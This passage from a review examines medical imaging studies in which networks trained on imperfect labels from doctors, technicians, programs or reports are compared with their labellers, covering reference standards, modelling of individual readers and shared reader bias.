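| Majority of the specialists, before discussion | 0.91 | 93.8% |
| Model | 0.84 | 85.8% |

The model matched individual doctors but did worse than either majority. The specialists had an advantage because they helped to set the consensus. The model was also at a disadvantage because the researchers had tuned it to miss as little disease as possible, which made it grade too severely. Krause and colleagues do not report how accurate the people who labelled the training photographs were, so the study does not show a student surpassing its supervisors.

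The study shows that a weaker reference standard can make an improvement look smaller. The researchers measured performance with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Sharper photographs raised the AUC for detecting mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when the standard was the adjudicated consensus. The same change seemed to help only slightly when the standard was the specialists' majority verdict.

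Guan and colleagues used a similar panel to test a network trained on grades from 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees. To keep the test independent, they removed all grades by doctors who had also graded test photographs. Their best network misgraded 20.58% of the test photographs. They do not report the doctors' error rate on those photographs, so this study also does not show whether the student was better than the doctors.

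### Students scored against their own labellers

The most direct comparison comes from a study of brain tumours. Mitchell, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep neural network to locate and segment brain tumors*, trained a network on 641 MRI exams in which technicians had outlined the tumours and a supervisor who was not a neuroradiologist had checked the outlines. On 100 other exams, the network's outlines overlapped well with the technicians', with an average Dice coefficient of 0.87 (1 means identical). But any difference between the outlines lowers this score, even where the technician was wrong.

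Mitchell and colleagues therefore had 20 neuroradiologists score the network's and the technicians' tumour outlines from 0 to 10 without knowing which was which. The network's outlines averaged 7.31 and the technicians' averaged 6.97 (p < 0.00007). In the exam where the two outlines overlapped least, the technician had marked bright areas near the brain's fluid-filled spaces as tumour. Such areas usually indicate small blood vessel disease, and the network left them out.

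The advantage is modest. Four radiologists scored each exam, so the 400 comparisons are not fully independent, and the p-value may be too small if the calculation ignored this. Radiologists' visual judgments are also a less certain standard than biopsies. The network started from random weights, so it was not a pretrained strong student. It more likely surpassed the technicians by averaging out their occasional mistakes.

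In *Self-supervised learning for label-free segmentation in cardiac ultrasound* (Ferreira, Lau and colleagues, 2025), the weak supervisor was a conventional image-processing program that drew rough outlines of the heart's chambers. The researchers trained networks on these outlines, stopped training early, corrected some of the networks' outlines using known anatomy, and retrained on the results. Chamber areas from the initial outlines explained 6% to 22% of the variation in clinicians' measurements, while areas from the final networks explained 53% to 81%. Part of this improvement came from the anatomical corrections, which added human knowledge.

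Ferreira and colleagues compared the ultrasound measurements with cardiac MRI, the usual gold standard, for 553 patients. For the size and function of the left ventricle, the networks' measurements explained 60% to 73% of the variation in the MRI results, and clinicians' measurements explained 67% to 77%. The student networks had far surpassed the program that labelled their data but were still slightly behind clinicians. On average, the networks underestimated the volume of the filled left ventricle by 58 mL, and clinicians underestimated it by 60 mL. No clinician had drawn the training outlines, so this shared error probably comes from ultrasound itself.

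| Study | Who made the labels? | Standard | Labeller's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Ophthalmologists and trainees | Adjudicated panel | Not reported | 20.58% error |
| Krause and colleagues | Screening graders and ophthalmologists | Adjudicated panel | Not reported | Kappa 0.84 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Technicians | Blinded neuroradiologists | 6.97 out of 10 | 7.31 out of 10 |
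| Ferreira and colleagues | Image-processing program | Clinicians' measurements | 6% to 22% of variation | 53% to 81% of variation |

None of these studies trained the same network on reference-standard labels, so they lack the strong ceiling needed to calculate performance gap recovered (PGR).

*Cellpose-SAM*, a preprint by Pachitariu, Rariden and Stringer, uses a stronger pretrained student, a network from the Segment Anything project adapted to outline cells. They report that the model matches human outlines substantially better than people match one another, and that it approaches the accuracy they estimate for a human consensus. They also estimate that a consensus could halve the error rate, so agreement between individual people is a low standard. Another weakness, common to any score based on human labels, is that the student may share the annotators' habits.

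Other tests limit the claim to familiar kinds of image. *Foundation cell segmentation models performance on live microscopy and spatial-omics data* found that Cellpose-SAM outlined more living cells than rival models but still missed a few. *Synthetic data enables human-grade microtubule analysis with foundation models for segmentation* tested models on thin filaments inside cells and found that Cellpose-SAM, with its default settings, detected nothing in 27% of the images.

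### Non-expert readers and tired ones

The tumour technicians were less qualified than the neuroradiologists who judged them, so that study is also evidence that non-expert labels can train a good student. *Deep learning with attention supervision for automated motion artefact detection* describes a network trained on labels that contained mistakes because the work was tedious. Operators had scored a very large set of heart scans for blurring caused by movement, which required concentration over long periods. The network was about as accurate as operators working attentively on a small sample.

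A direct test would train two copies of a student on the same images, one with novices' labels and the other with experts'. The skin-lesion dataset in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025) would be a good starting point, because it records whether an expert or a novice drew or checked each outline. It contains 5,111 outlines of 2,394 lesions by 15 annotators. In 23 of the images, the annotators' outlines did not overlap at all, so the test would also need an independent standard.

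### Using many readings well

An experimenter with a limited budget has to choose between one reading each of many scans and several readings each of fewer scans. Guan and colleagues provide a way to estimate which is better. They measure how much information a label carries about the truth, and assume that a noisy label is worth a proportional fraction of a correct one. With two equally common classes and readers who are right with probability $a$, that fraction is

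$$1 + \frac{a\ln a + (1-a)\ln(1-a)}{\ln 2}$$

For $a = 0.8$, a single reading is worth about 0.28 of a correct label, so 1,000 single readings are worth about 280 correct labels. Using the same 1,000 readings to label 333 scans by majority vote would be worth only about 170. Single readings are therefore better for training when scans are plentiful and errors are random. The test set still needs repeated readings because its labels have to be right.

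Guan and colleagues tested the rule on handwritten digits after randomly changing 80% of the labels. The rule predicted that 60,000 such labels would be as useful as 1,148 correct ones, and the actual figure was about 1,000. The network misclassified only 8.23% of new digits. Doctors' mistakes are much less random, so the rule probably overstates how useful their labels are.

**Modelling each reader** makes use of the fact that some doctors are more reliable than others. For the retinal photographs, Guan and colleagues did this in two stages:

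1. They gave the network a separate output for each of 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs, and one output for all the others. Each output learned to predict that doctor's grades.
2. They froze the network and learned a weight for each output. For every training photograph, they combined the predictions for doctors who had not graded it and adjusted the weights to match the grades from those who had.

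A network trained on the doctors' average opinion had an error rate of 23.83%. Predicting each doctor's opinion separately and averaging the predictions equally lowered it to 21.86%, and averaging them with learned weights lowered it to 20.58%. Letting the weights vary by photograph gave no further improvement.

An older approach estimates each reader's reliability first, then uses it to correct the labels before training. On these photographs, it lowered the error rate by only 0.09 points. GLAD, a 2009 method described in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), also estimates each example's difficulty, so a mistake on a difficult scan need not mean that the reader is careless. All these methods learn reliability from other readers' opinions, so the only doctor to recognise a rare sign may look unreliable.

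Adjudicating a small set of images can bring in better labels without relabelling everything. Krause and colleagues adjudicated 3,737 photographs, 0.22% of the total, and used them only to choose settings such as image resolution. They credit this with a significant improvement, but they also enlarged the training set and changed the network, so the effect of adjudication alone is unknown. In a weak-to-strong experiment, using such a set to choose settings would give the student indirect help from correct labels.

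It is safest to have different people provide the training labels, the reference labels and the comparison readings. *Effects of a comprehensive brain computed tomography deep learning model* used 143 radiologists to label the training scans, three neuroradiologists to settle the test labels, and 32 other radiologists to read the test scans for comparison. The study would also need test readings from some of the 143 to show whether the student had surpassed its supervisors.

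### Labels taken from reports

Hospitals already have written reports for most of their scans, and a program can convert these reports into labels. A label can be wrong because the radiologist missed something or because the program misread the report. If the report is right for 90% of scans and the program interprets 97% of reports correctly, about 88% of the labels are right, assuming the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. A student can probably average out much of the program's random misreading, but not the errors that arise when radiologists regularly leave out a finding.

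In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, labels extracted from chest X-ray reports agreed with an expert consensus at a kappa of 0.939. If half the X-rays were abnormal, that would correspond to an error rate of about 3%. To surpass these labels, a student trained on them would have to make fewer errors against the same consensus. The possible improvement is so small that testing for it would require thousands of X-rays.

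The consensus also has to come from the images rather than the reports. In *Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets*, neuroradiologists labelled 3,000 examinations from the reports, then relabelled 250 of them from the scans. Comparing a program's labels with the report-based ones measures how well it reads reports, but finding errors in the reports themselves requires the image-based ones.

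### Mistakes that more readers cannot correct

*Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* (Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell, 2023) simulated reading errors by changing 5% to 25% of the labels on 1,000 children's chest X-rays. An ordinary network's AUC ranged from 65% to 79%. Adding a loss that penalised the network for giving different answers to two altered copies of the same X-ray raised the range to 75–84%.

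Hibi and colleagues conclude that this network usually beat the individual biased readers, but the published ranges do not support that. A simulated reader who mislabels 5% of each class has an AUC of 95%, so the network could have beaten only the readers with error rates of about 20% or more. The simulated bias was also easier to correct than a real one, because it changed labels in one direction on randomly chosen X-rays, while a real reader's bias would depend on what the X-ray looks like. Hibi and colleagues consider a bias shared by all readers nearly impossible to correct.

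The retinal study has an example of such a bias. By majority vote, the specialists missed 25 of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease, grading 22 of them as completely healthy, and these cases were identified only through discussion. The ophthalmologists' majority verdicts were most often wrong because of missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. A student trained on majority verdicts would learn to overlook such signs too.

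Even experts can barely detect some conditions on the images they would label. In *A novel deep learning model for a computed tomography diagnosis*, three experienced cardiologists looked for plaque erosion, a kind of damage to the lining of the heart's arteries, on CT scans. They detected only 13% to 16% of cases, while a model detected 87%. One cardiologist reported erosion in 12.9% of the patients who had it and 12.0% of those who did not, so a student would have learned almost nothing from that reader's labels. Another reported it more often in patients without it. The test was small, with apparently only 31 cases of erosion, but the model could hardly have learned to detect erosion from labels like these. For such conditions, the training labels have to come from a better test, which means the student is no longer learning from a weak supervisor.

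A student that surpasses its labellers at one hospital may fail at another. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tests this with tissue slides from a new hospital. Ferreira and colleagues also tested their heart networks on ultrasound scans from 10,030 outside patients, and the outlines of the left ventricle had an average Dice coefficient of 0.89. Testing at a second hospital is most informative when that hospital has its own reference standard, because its readers may make the same errors as the first hospital's readers.
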